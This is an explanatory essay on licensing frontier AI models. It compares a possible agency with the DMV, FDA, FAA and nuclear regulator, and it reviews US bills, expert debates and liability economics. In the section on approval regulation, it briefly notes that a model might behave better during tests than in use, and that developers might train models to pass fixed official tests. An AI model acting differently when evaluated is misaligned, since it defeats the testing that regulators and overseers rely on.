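# Licensing advanced AI: the comparison with the DMV, and the evidence on whether safety regulation harms industries

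## What a licensing agency for AI would do, and what the DMV does

A licence is permission from a public body to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and that body can suspend or withdraw it. Most Americans get their first licence from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state office that tests drivers. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed an agency with similar powers over advanced artificial intelligence. A company would need the agency's permission to train a powerful AI model (a development licence), to release one (a deployment licence), or both. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

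Supporters point out that medicines and air travel grew into large industries under strict safety rules. Critics answer that licensing slows innovation and that agencies tend to end up serving the firms they regulate. Both sides draw comparisons with existing agencies, which do different things. A DMV licenses drivers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves individual medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs and licenses pilots and airlines.

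### From liability to approval

Licensing is at the strict end of a range of policy instruments, and liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is at the other. Manufacturers don't need permission to sell a toaster, but a shopper whose new toaster catches fire can sue, and the prospect of such suits gives manufacturers a reason to build safer ones. Liability works less well when the victim cannot prove the cause, or when the damage exceeds what the firm could pay. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) traces much of the support for AI licensing to this last worry, that some harms might be so severe that a rule which applies only afterwards comes too late.

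Registration requires a little more. A factory that makes jam for American shops must register with the FDA, but it does not need the agency's approval to start production. The agency then knows who is in the business and where to go when people fall ill.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets an official standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. Every new car sold in the United States carries a label with the manufacturer's declaration, usually in the driver's door frame. In a third-party audit, someone other than the firm or the government does the checking. Companies listed on a stock exchange, for example, must have an accounting firm examine their yearly accounts. The persistent weakness of this arrangement is that the company picks and pays the auditor.

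Approval regulation is stricter still. The maker may sell a product only after its tests have satisfied a regulator, as with new medicines. A drug maker has to wait while the regulator decides, whereas a toaster maker can keep selling. Delays by the agency therefore harm the firm, and perhaps the patient, in a way they don't under lighter forms of regulation. Aviation eases this problem through delegated certification, in which the regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff do part of the approval work.

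Real industries mix these instruments. Car makers certify their own designs and can be sued for defects, and their customers need a licence to drive. Existing state laws on frontier AI use some of the lighter instruments. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks (a company's written plan for handling severe risks) and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

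### What a DMV does

Each of the fifty states has its own arrangement for what people call "the DMV." In Texas, for example, the Department of Public Safety licenses drivers and the Department of Motor Vehicles registers cars. But the tasks are much the same in every state.

A new driver must typically pass an eyesight check, a written test on the rules of the road, and a driving test with an examiner. Driving a heavy truck or bus requires a separate commercial licence with harder tests. Licences expire after some years, but renewal often requires little more than a form and a photograph, so the state tests most people's driving only once.

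The DMV also registers vehicles. It records the owner, issues number plates and collects a fee, and in many states the car must pass an emissions or safety inspection before the owner can renew the registration. Nearly every state requires liability insurance. In many of them, the insurer notifies the DMV when a policy lapses, and the DMV can then suspend the registration. These insurance rules support liability law, since a court judgment is worth little against a driver with no money.

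The DMV can also suspend any driver's licence, even long after the test. Courts report convictions to the DMV, which counts them against the driver, and a drunk driver or persistent speeder loses the right to drive for months or years.

A DMV does not approve car designs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, writes the safety standards for new cars, and manufacturers certify that they meet them. The agency buys some models from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall. (California's DMV, which issues permits for self-driving cars, is a partial exception to this division of labour.)

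"A DMV for AI" could therefore mean an exam for the people who operate AI systems, a register of models, compulsory insurance, or the power to take a model out of service. The main bills in Congress would require an examination of the model itself, which no DMV does for ordinary cars, so it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

### Where a licence for AI could attach

Smith, then a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides making a frontier model into three stages. A company builds or rents a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, trains the model there, and then deploys it. In his example, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model there, and later for a deployment licence to offer the model to customers. A government could also license the company itself,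 or the people who use the model.

Data centres are the easiest of these to find, because they are large, expensive and fixed in one place. A data centre licence could set rules on physical and computer security, and require the owner to know who is renting the chips. The regulator would learn little from it about what any particular model can do.

A regulator that licenses developers would mainly assess each organisation's security, staff, and procedures for stopping when a test goes badly. It could withdraw a careless firm's licence without having to show that a particular model is dangerous.

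A regulator issuing development licences would have to decide whether to allow a training run before the model exists. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and stress that such capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They suggest starting with models trained using more than some very large amount of computation. They acknowledge that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and that better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation.

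A deployment licence avoids this, because by then there is a finished model to test. But it comes late. Smith points to the risk that a rival state steals the model from a poorly secured data centre before anyone has applied to release it. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Suspending a licence, which matters so much for drivers, is effective only for some models. A company can switch off a model that customers use through its website. But if it has published the model in full, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone may already have a copy, and withdrawing the licence will not remove those copies.

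Licensing users would be closest to what a DMV does. For example, a government might let only vetted security firms use a model's most powerful hacking abilities. This would work only if the developer could keep everyone else from using them.

These options can be combined. Smith describes a single licence that a company obtains before training and keeps by meeting conditions throughout. He also describes a deployment licence that a company gets only if it trained the model securely. His conditions are protection against theft and leaks, testing for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and monitoring once the model is in use.

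Testing is the weak point of AI licensing. A licensing exam has to separate safe applicants from unsafe ones, and Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of outside verification, concedes that testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. It therefore argues for licensing private testing firms, on the ground that a paid profession would attract the money and talent to develop the tests. That may well be right, but an agency that opened tomorrow would still be granting or refusing licences on evidence that its own examiners regard as incomplete.

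### The proposals, from 2023 to December 2026

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Altman proposed an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could take those licences away. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. It was unusual for the head of a leading company to ask that his own products require a licence, and some listeners suspected that he wanted to keep out smaller rivals.

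Anderljung and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme that summer, in a paper whose many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The scheme had three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are developing, and ways to secure compliance. They proposed licensing only as one option for securing compliance, alongside a supervisory authority that could punish violations. They were more confident about licensing deployment than development, which they qualified with "potentially".

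In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline of a law, without bill text, that centred on an independent oversight body. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with this body and hold a licence. Licence holders would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Two years later the same senators introduced a bill that would bar advanced AI systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One stated purpose of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to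 give Congress data for later regulation.

Calls for licensing grew in 2026. In October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI models. By early December four bills or drafts were circulating in Congress, none of which is law.

| Proposal | What a developer would face before release | Who would examine the model | Stage reached |
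|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval for each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Announced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with a power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
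| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Plans submitted before development and final approval before public release; no superintelligence at all | A new federal department | Introduced |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The paper counts only MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime, and adds that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, whereas FRONTIER would let them release it unless the government used its power to block it.

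FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. This definition does not cover everyday harms like bad advice or lost work.

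Hashim and colleagues read SAFE AI as going furthest of the three. Government staff would test models before a company used them even internally, which a licence covering only deployment would miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of these provisions would start only after 18 months, a period in which frontier models change a great deal.

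The fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines licensing with a ban. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After that, companies would submit plans before development and need approval before release. Superintelligence would remain illegal throughout, and individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban's reach depends on how officials interpret "broad", and a strict interpretation might cover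 models already on sale.

Sponsors of both the SAFE AI and the Sanders–Casar proposals compare AI with other industries. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself." Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Both have a point about purely voluntary rules in dangerous industries. But car makers certify their own designs, under binding standards and the threat of recall, so the comparison supports binding rules more clearly than it supports approval before sale.

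### What "harm to an industry" can mean

Critics of licensing often say that it harms the industry, which can mean at least five outcomes. Smith, who favours licensing, conflates two of them when he warns that badly drawn rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies or halt progress. The first is about the number of firms and the second is about innovation, and a rule could easily cause one without the other.

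- **Fewer sales.** Customers buy less of the product, because it costs more, arrives later or never reaches the market. Sales can also rise under a safety rule if it reassures nervous buyers.
- **Fewer firms.** Some companies close, and others never start. The survivors may sell more than before, so total sales can hold steady while the number of firms falls.
- **Higher prices.** Firms pass on the cost of tests and paperwork, or charge more because they have fewer competitors. If the product is also safer, part of the higher price buys something of value.
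- **Slower innovation.** New products come later, or there are fewer of them. Counting products is easy, but if the missing ones would have been useless or dangerous, the count exaggerates the loss.
- **Lost jobs.** Employment falls in the regulated firms. Compliance departments and testing companies may hire at the same time, which helps the people they hire but adds to costs.

The losses also fall on different people. A rule that raises prices and keeps out newcomers hurts customers and would-be founders, but an established company might welcome it, and an industry association may then report that business is good.

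The effect of a rule on any of the five should be judged against what would have happened without it. Air travel grew enormously under strict regulation, but it might have grown faster or slower under looser rules, and one can't tell which from the growth figures alone. Likewise, if orders for a product collapse the year after a licensing law takes effect, and a recession began in the same year, a researcher needs to look at a similar industry that went through the recession without the law before attributing the collapse to the law.

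## How far the comparisons with the DMV, the FDA and other agencies hold

### Two uses of the DMV

Both supporters and opponents of licensing AI can use the comparison with the DMV. Supporters can argue that licensing a dangerous activity is ordinary, since drivers need a licence and hardly anyone objects. Opponents can argue that an AI agency would be slow and that its staff would not understand what they were licensing.

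Comparisons that support licensing AI are easier to find than ones that oppose it. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines like driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. Other supporters compare AI with other things that need permits. An essay in Lawfare complained that there was more public oversight of an apartment building under construction than of a frontier model. At the 2023 hearing where Altman proposed his agency, Senator Lindsey Graham used the example of nuclear power, saying that nobody can simply decide to build a reactor because a commission has to license it. Altman agreed that AI tools need licences too, according to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, said only that some tools "potentially" do,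 and saw no need for a new agency.

The comparison is a fair answer to the objection that a licence is an extraordinary demand. It doesn't show what Congress should license, or whether an examiner could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Hostile comparisons with the DMV draw on its reputation for inefficiency. Greenhut (2018), in a column against government-run healthcare, called the DMV the "poster child for government inefficiency". Greenhut granted that other agencies are far worse, and that people single out the DMV because they have to deal with it in person. The column is not about AI, but critics of AI licensing make much the same complaint without naming the DMV. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* warns that investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a licence, and that officials' discretion would attract lobbyists. Mangu-Ward, writing in Reason, sees no reason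 to expect politicians or bureaucrats to judge well whether companies should build these AI systems.

The DMV's queues are a poor guide to how slow an AI agency would be, because the DMV handles millions of small transactions and an AI agency would receive a few very large applications. The FDA is a better guide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft, says that FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug. Ten months is a small part of a drug's commercial life, but a developer may have replaced an AI model by then.

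The criticism that regulators lack skill is more serious for an AI agency than for a DMV. A driving examiner tests a skill that most adults have, while an AI agency would check the work of some of the best-paid engineers in the world. David Krueger, an AI researcher who favours regulation, acknowledged to Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies can pay much higher salaries and that closing the talent gap would take a long time. Private testing firms could pay more than a government, but the agency would still need enough skill to tell a good testing firm from a bad one.

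### Five regulators side by side

| | DMV | FDA (medicines) | FAA | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | An AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | The driver; the car needs only registration | Each medicine, for stated conditions | Each aircraft design, plus pilots and airlines | Each reactor and its operators | The model, the developer or the data centre |
| Is there a test of safety? | Yes, a short drive | Yes, trials on patients | Yes, on the ground and in flight | Yes, but much of it is calculation | Only in part |
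| Range of uses | Driving | A few illnesses, though doctors may prescribe more widely | Flying | Mostly making electricity | Almost any task on a computer |
| Speed of change | Driving hardly changes | The molecule stays the same | Designs last for decades | Reactors last for decades | New models within months, and users alter them |
| One bad failure | Usually a few deaths | Harm to thousands before anyone notices | Hundreds of deaths | Contamination of a region | Disputed, from a wrong answer to mass death |
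| Can the regulator call it back? | It can suspend the driver | Yes, apart from doses already taken | It can ground a fleet | It can shut the reactor | Only if the developer never published the model |

The DMV is the worst fit because it tests people for a single activity that has barely changed in decades, and an unsafe driver who gets a license can do only limited damage. The nuclear regulator is the closest match on the size of the worst accident, if the more pessimistic AI researchers are right, but it oversees a small number of fixed sites that change very slowly. An AI agency would face possible disasters on a nuclear scale from a product that changes as fast as software, and none of the four existing agencies has had to handle that combination.

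AI's range of uses is the biggest problem for these comparisons. An FDA reviewer can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure and what it does to the liver, but a reviewer of a general-purpose model can't list everything customers will do with it. From the New World concludes that licensing AI would be like regulating statistics, because AI is a set of methods, not an object. This is a good objection to licensing AI in general, but a weaker one to rules for the few models that cost $100 million or more to train, because those are identifiable products with known makers.

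### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated these comparisons at length in late 2025. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

The institute had just called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover harmless systems that solve old mathematical problems or speed up science. Tegmark's answer turned the debate to licensing. He said the law could instead name the harms that society won't accept, such as help with bioweapons or the overthrow of the government, and leave the company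 to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them.

Tegmark wanted the burden of proof on companies, as it is for drug makers. His example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused birth defects. He put the American toll at over 100,000 babies, but *Certified Safe* gives 17. Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative, and that the FAA asks manufacturers for positive statements about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a particular standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark accepted this and said that regulators mainly want a number, such as the average flight hours between failures, or a chance of meltdown below one in 10,000 years for a reactor. The company can then choose how to reach it.

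These two descriptions fit together, because engineers work out the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. But that makes it harder to answer Ball's next question, which was what the positive statements would be for a system that does almost everything. Nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a language model. Tegmark and three graduate students tried to calculate how often a popular plan for controlling superintelligence would fail, and got 92% in their most optimistic scenario. The attempt is serious, but nobody can check its assumptions against a real case. Ball suggested, as a compromise, that if Tegmark could turn the worry into a test with a pass mark, the labs would probably run it without a law. They may well do so, but a licence matters most when a company fails the test and wants to release the model anyway.

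Tegmark said that America has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence." Ball said that America over-regulates sandwiches, and that nobody regulates a sandwich shop's use of computers to order ham. Tegmark also pointed out that someone has to check a restaurant's kitchen before it opens. But nobody approves each sandwich, so the comparison supports licensing AI companies better than it supports approving every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had already argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

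The sandwich line is also out of date. Three states now have laws on frontier AI, and Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that an officially voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing regime in practice.

Tegmark proposed risk classes to keep red tape away from harmless products. A translation program would face very light requirements, and a leading model for designing DNA would face heavy ones. Tegmark attributed such classes to drugs, but the FDA uses them for medical devices, and normally only the riskiest class goes through full approval. The idea is sensible, and several AI companies already sort their own models by level of danger. But someone has to assign the class before the dangerous ability appears. This is easier for a hip implant than for a general-purpose model, which can gain abilities that its developer did not plan.

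They also disagreed about when to write the rules. Ball described the usual American sequence, in which people use a technology, courts deal with the injuries, and standards follow from experience. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars but said it fails when a single mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs. Ball conceded that liability cannot deal with a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but preferred to block such disasters at a later stage, for example by making DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Screening could stop some home-made viruses, but it would not stop a cyberattack, which does not involve a DNA manufacturer. Ball expected general standards for AI models to take a decade or more of gradual work, possibly continuing after superintelligence arrived. That is late if liability cannot deal with pandemic-scale disasters in the meantime.

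Ball's best political argument was that a broad technology threatens many established interests, which would use a licensing agency to protect themselves. Ball was not much worried by the idea of the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but thought that a board that included union representatives and also had to consider the economy might block a useful model because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark admitted that such decisions could get "very political" and suggested starting with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the model won't overthrow the government.

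Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had asked for much more. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, its statement with the youth organisation Encode Justice, supports a licensing regime that covers bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as weapons of mass destruction. The regime would refuse deployment unless the developer showed that the system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable". Reasonable people disagree about what is fair, so an agency with that brief would be making political decisions from the start. But Congress can write a narrow brief. The FAA does not reject an aircraft because it would put railway workers out of a job, and the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage. There is a real risk, though no certainty, that a later Congress would widen the brief.

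Ball also claimed that an approval regime could be worse for safety as well as for innovation, but the evidence was weak. Ball's main example was that the FDA designed its trials for large groups of patients with the same disease and now struggles with treatments made for one person. That would mean patients are missing out on good treatments, but it wouldn't show that approval makes medicines more dangerous. When asked whether to close the FDA, Ball said that it needs profound reform and that drugs still need testing before people take them.

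Licensing could more plausibly reduce safety in other ways. Developers might train models to pass a fixed set of official tests while new dangers went unexamined. And if only an approved few may study the most powerful systems, as Ball feared under a ban, they gain a dangerous monopoly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) likewise warns that regulation could do more harm than it prevents, partly because nobody will truly understand advanced AI before it exists. An agency could make its tests harder to train for by changing them often and keeping some secret. The monopoly is harder to prevent, since licensing works by restricting who may do the work.

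Near the end, the host, Liron Shapira, asked Tegmark and Ball for the probability of catastrophe. Tegmark said over 90% without something like an FDA for AI. Ball said about 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot. Shapira thought the rest of their disagreement followed from this gap. The gap explains why Tegmark would accept a twenty-year delay and Ball would not. It doesn't settle whether an agency could do the job, because a higher probability of disaster makes a good test more valuable but doesn't create one.

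### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, treat that practical question more carefully than either debater. They ask what has to be true for approval regulation to function, and decline to judge whether it is efficient, even for medicines. They were writing at Harvard after a year of loose talk about an "FDA for AI". In 2026 Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, renewed the call for drug-style regulation after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in software.

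In their account, the regulator's veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm does. The veto also affects how firms behave between applications. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the people who will judge the next one. That incentive carries over well to AI, because every leading developer is always preparing another model.

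The regulator also has to know what it is approving. A drug regulator approves a molecule, and it can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same one. An AI model is less stable because customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, either of which may change what it can do. It is unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. A failed drug can also be stored without harming anyone, but a thief can copy and use an AI model that its developer decided not to release.

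The regulator must be able to find the firms and see what they are doing. Anyone who tests a new drug on Americans needs permission first, and hospitals, insurers and universities would notice most attempts to do so without it. AI has few such institutions around it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Even the FDA's oversight is incomplete. Companies had promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

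Carpenter and Ezell put most weight on the difficulty of measuring AI's risks. Doctors know from long experience that harmful drugs tend to damage the liver or the heart, and they know how to detect the damage. A trial with enough patients gives a usable estimate of how often it happens. Some of the worst outcomes for AI have never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate their frequency. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but testers look only for problems they can imagine. Similarly, the stress tests that banking regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

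*Certified Safe*, published the same year, cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper and proposes a design that would meet some of its objections. Only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would need approval, so applicants would be few and easy to identify. The process would start before training, with an authorisation covering security and the expected growth in abilities, so the rules would apply even to a model that nobody planned to release. During training, the regulator would write specific requirements and the company would propose an experiment for each. The regulator could later order a recall.

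This partly addresses scope and visibility, but the threshold is the weak part. *Certified Safe* itself notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models, and lowering it would subject many more firms to regulation.

*Certified Safe* has less of an answer on measuring risk. The list of requirements resembles what Ball said the FAA asks for, positive statements that an engineer can check, but the paper admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list or design experiments that would demonstrate each item. Its first recommendation is better evaluation methods. The two works agree more than their titles suggest. Carpenter and Ezell say their objections don't prove that approval is impossible, and they point out that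 the FDA took decades to acquire its powers. From 1906 the federal government could remove bad medicines from the market, but it could not block new ones until the 1930s. They suggest that AI regulators could learn from lighter rules in the same way, though the worst accident might happen before regulators have learned enough.

### A driver's licence for users

The most literal version of the DMV comparison would license the people who use AI. joshua w proposed an "AI driver's licence" on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have a strong interest in AI risk. Users of advanced systems would take a course on ethics and safety, perhaps five to twelve hours long, and pass an exam. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would check that AI companies served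 only licensed users.

A driving test makes sense because poor driving causes many crashes, and lessons help people drive better. Training can also prevent some harm from AI. For example, an office worker who learns that chatbots invent facts may stop pasting their answers into contracts. But the proposal is aimed mainly at misuse, and someone who wants to write a computer virus can still pass an ethics exam. A background check might catch a few such people, though the proposal leaves it out to save time and money. The identity check may be more useful than the exam, since people behave differently when a company knows their name and can end their access.

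The proposal takes its definition of an advanced system from the "high risk" category of the European Union's AI Act. That category mostly covers sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, so a very capable general chatbot could fall outside it. Users could also avoid the licence requirement by using a foreign service or by downloading a model and running it at home. Licensing users also does not prevent a model from misbehaving when its user is careful. The proposal acknowledges that it does not address existential risks.

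Pfotenhauer and colleagues' version tests the machine, which is closer to what Congress is considering. But a driving test can be short only because the candidate is human. An examiner who sees a teenager brake for a cyclist can assume that the teenager will also brake for a horse. That assumption is unsafe with a machine, so a familiar-looking exam could lead people to trust the machine more than they should.

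### "Regulated industries thrive"

Even if the comparisons held perfectly, they would not by themselves show that licensing is harmless. Supporters infer from the growth of medicines and air travel that strict rules would not hurt AI. Tegmark went further and predicted a "golden age" of AI under an FDA-style agency, arguing that the first company to meet the standards would make the most money.

An industry's growth under a licensing law cannot, on its own, show whether the law helped or harmed it. Suppose an industry grows by 6% a year for thirty years under such a law, reaching 5.7 times its original size. If it would have grown by 8% a year without the law, it would have reached ten times its original size, so the law left it over 40% smaller. If it would have grown by only 4% a year, because frightened customers stayed away, it would have reached 3.2 times its original size, so the law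 left it much larger.

The examples also suffer from survivorship bias. People think of medicines and airlines because those industries are large, and would not think of an industry that licensing had kept small. Nuclear power is an exception, since Graham and Tegmark both cited it as a model of sensible licensing even though American reactor construction stalled for decades. Licensing may not have caused the stall, but anyone who credits the FAA with the growth of air travel should be equally willing to blame the nuclear regulator for it.

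Ball, on the other side of the debate, also chose examples, naming computers, software and the internet as the "real growth areas" and crediting their light regulation. These industries are also survivors. They may have grown quickly because chips became cheap, or avoided strict rules because early software rarely caused deaths.

The effect of a safety law on sales is also hard to isolate because legislators often act after a disaster, as Congress did in 1938 after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. If sales fall the following year, the cause may be the new law or the memory of the deaths. A rise may mean that the law restored confidence or that people forgot about the deaths.

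Better evidence could repair the argument. A researcher could study every industry that came under licensing in a given period, including those that shrank, and choose the list before looking at the results. A stronger study would follow two groups of similar products or firms, only one of which came under a new rule, from before the change until well after it. Researchers can also compare countries that regulate the same product differently. Carpenter and Ezell note, for instance, that Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States and later tightened it. Where a government can assign inspections or licences by lottery, random assignment removes most other differences between the groups.

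Such a study would have to count the accidents a rule prevented as well as the products it delayed. Applying its results to AI would also require knowing why the rule was costly. If most of the cost came from waiting for a decision, a similar rule would probably hurt AI developers more than drug makers, because AI products go out of date much sooner.

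## What economic theory predicts about licensing

Economists' models show where the costs and benefits of licensing AI would come from, but they can't measure what a licence would cost. Most start from liability, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will take care without being ordered to. Requiring approval in advance is therefore worthwhile only where the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make firms careful, and only if it costs less than the accidents it prevents.

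### When lawsuits are not enough

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Firms usually know their own products better than officials do. Under liability, a firm can use that knowledge to choose suitable precautions, while a regulator often has to set one standard for all firms. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows that the best uniform standard is the one that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous firms spend too little. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, which counts against licensing. But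 the government sometimes knows more. An official who has read classified research on biological weapons may judge better than the developer whether a model's answers would help someone make one.

Licensing is easier to justify when firms can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, points out that firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets. Such a firm takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity, because it can't lose more than it owns.

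Victims may also fail to sue, usually because they can't trace the harm or because each of them lost too little to bother. Someone who loses $300 to a fraudulent email can't know which AI model wrote it. Courts can make up for this by raising damages. If only one harm in four leads to a judgment, a firm that pays four times the damage in each judgment will, on average, pay for all the harm it causes. Raising damages doesn't help if the firm could not have paid even the original sum.

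The cost of running each system is harder to judge. Courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, while an agency reviews every applicant. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore concludes that lawsuits are the better tool for very unlikely events. An AI catastrophe is, one hopes, a very unlikely event. But the same work prefers regulation where firms are too poor to pay for the harm, and an AI catastrophe would fit that description too. Inability to pay should weigh more heavily here, because a cheap court system achieves little if the prospect of a lawsuit changes nobody's behaviour. (Nor are the courts cheap once they are in use. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.)

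Shavell thought that existing law sensibly leaves typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause harm of both kinds. Liability should work reasonably well when a chatbot gives a small business bad tax advice, because the business knows what happened and the developer can afford to pay, but it would not work if AI caused a pandemic.

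### A worked example

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and *q* is the chance that the victims sue. The last term is the harm, *h*, or the firm's assets, *y*, whichever is smaller. Society's total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The firm chooses what is best for society if its victims are certain to sue and it can pay them in full.

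Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. Precautions costing $2 billion would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $2 billion. Society would gain from the precautions, because they would prevent $8 billion in expected harm for $2 billion.

The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so even if the victims are certain to sue, the precautions only reduce its expected liability from $100 million to $20 million. A firm that cares only about liability won't spend $2 billion on precautions that save it $80 million.

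A licence could make it spend the money, leaving society $6 billion better off before counting the cost of the wait. If each month of delay costs society $1 billion in benefits that people would have had from the model, the licence pays for itself only if the delay is shorter than six months. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Expected harm avoided | Gain after paying for precautions | Longest delay worth accepting |
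|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $6 billion | 6 months |
| Each month of delay costs $3 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion | 2 months |
| The chance falls from 5% to 1% | $40 billion | $38 billion | 38 months |
| The chance falls only from 1% to 0.8% | $2 billion | Nothing | None |
| The harm would be $100 billion | $0.8 billion | A loss of $1.2 billion | None |

The result depends most on the size of the risk and on how much the precautions reduce it, and nobody knows either number. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI's risks are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to judge whether licensing is worth its cost. If experts can't tell a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance, they can't tell whether a three-year wait is well worth it or whether even the precautions are a waste of money.

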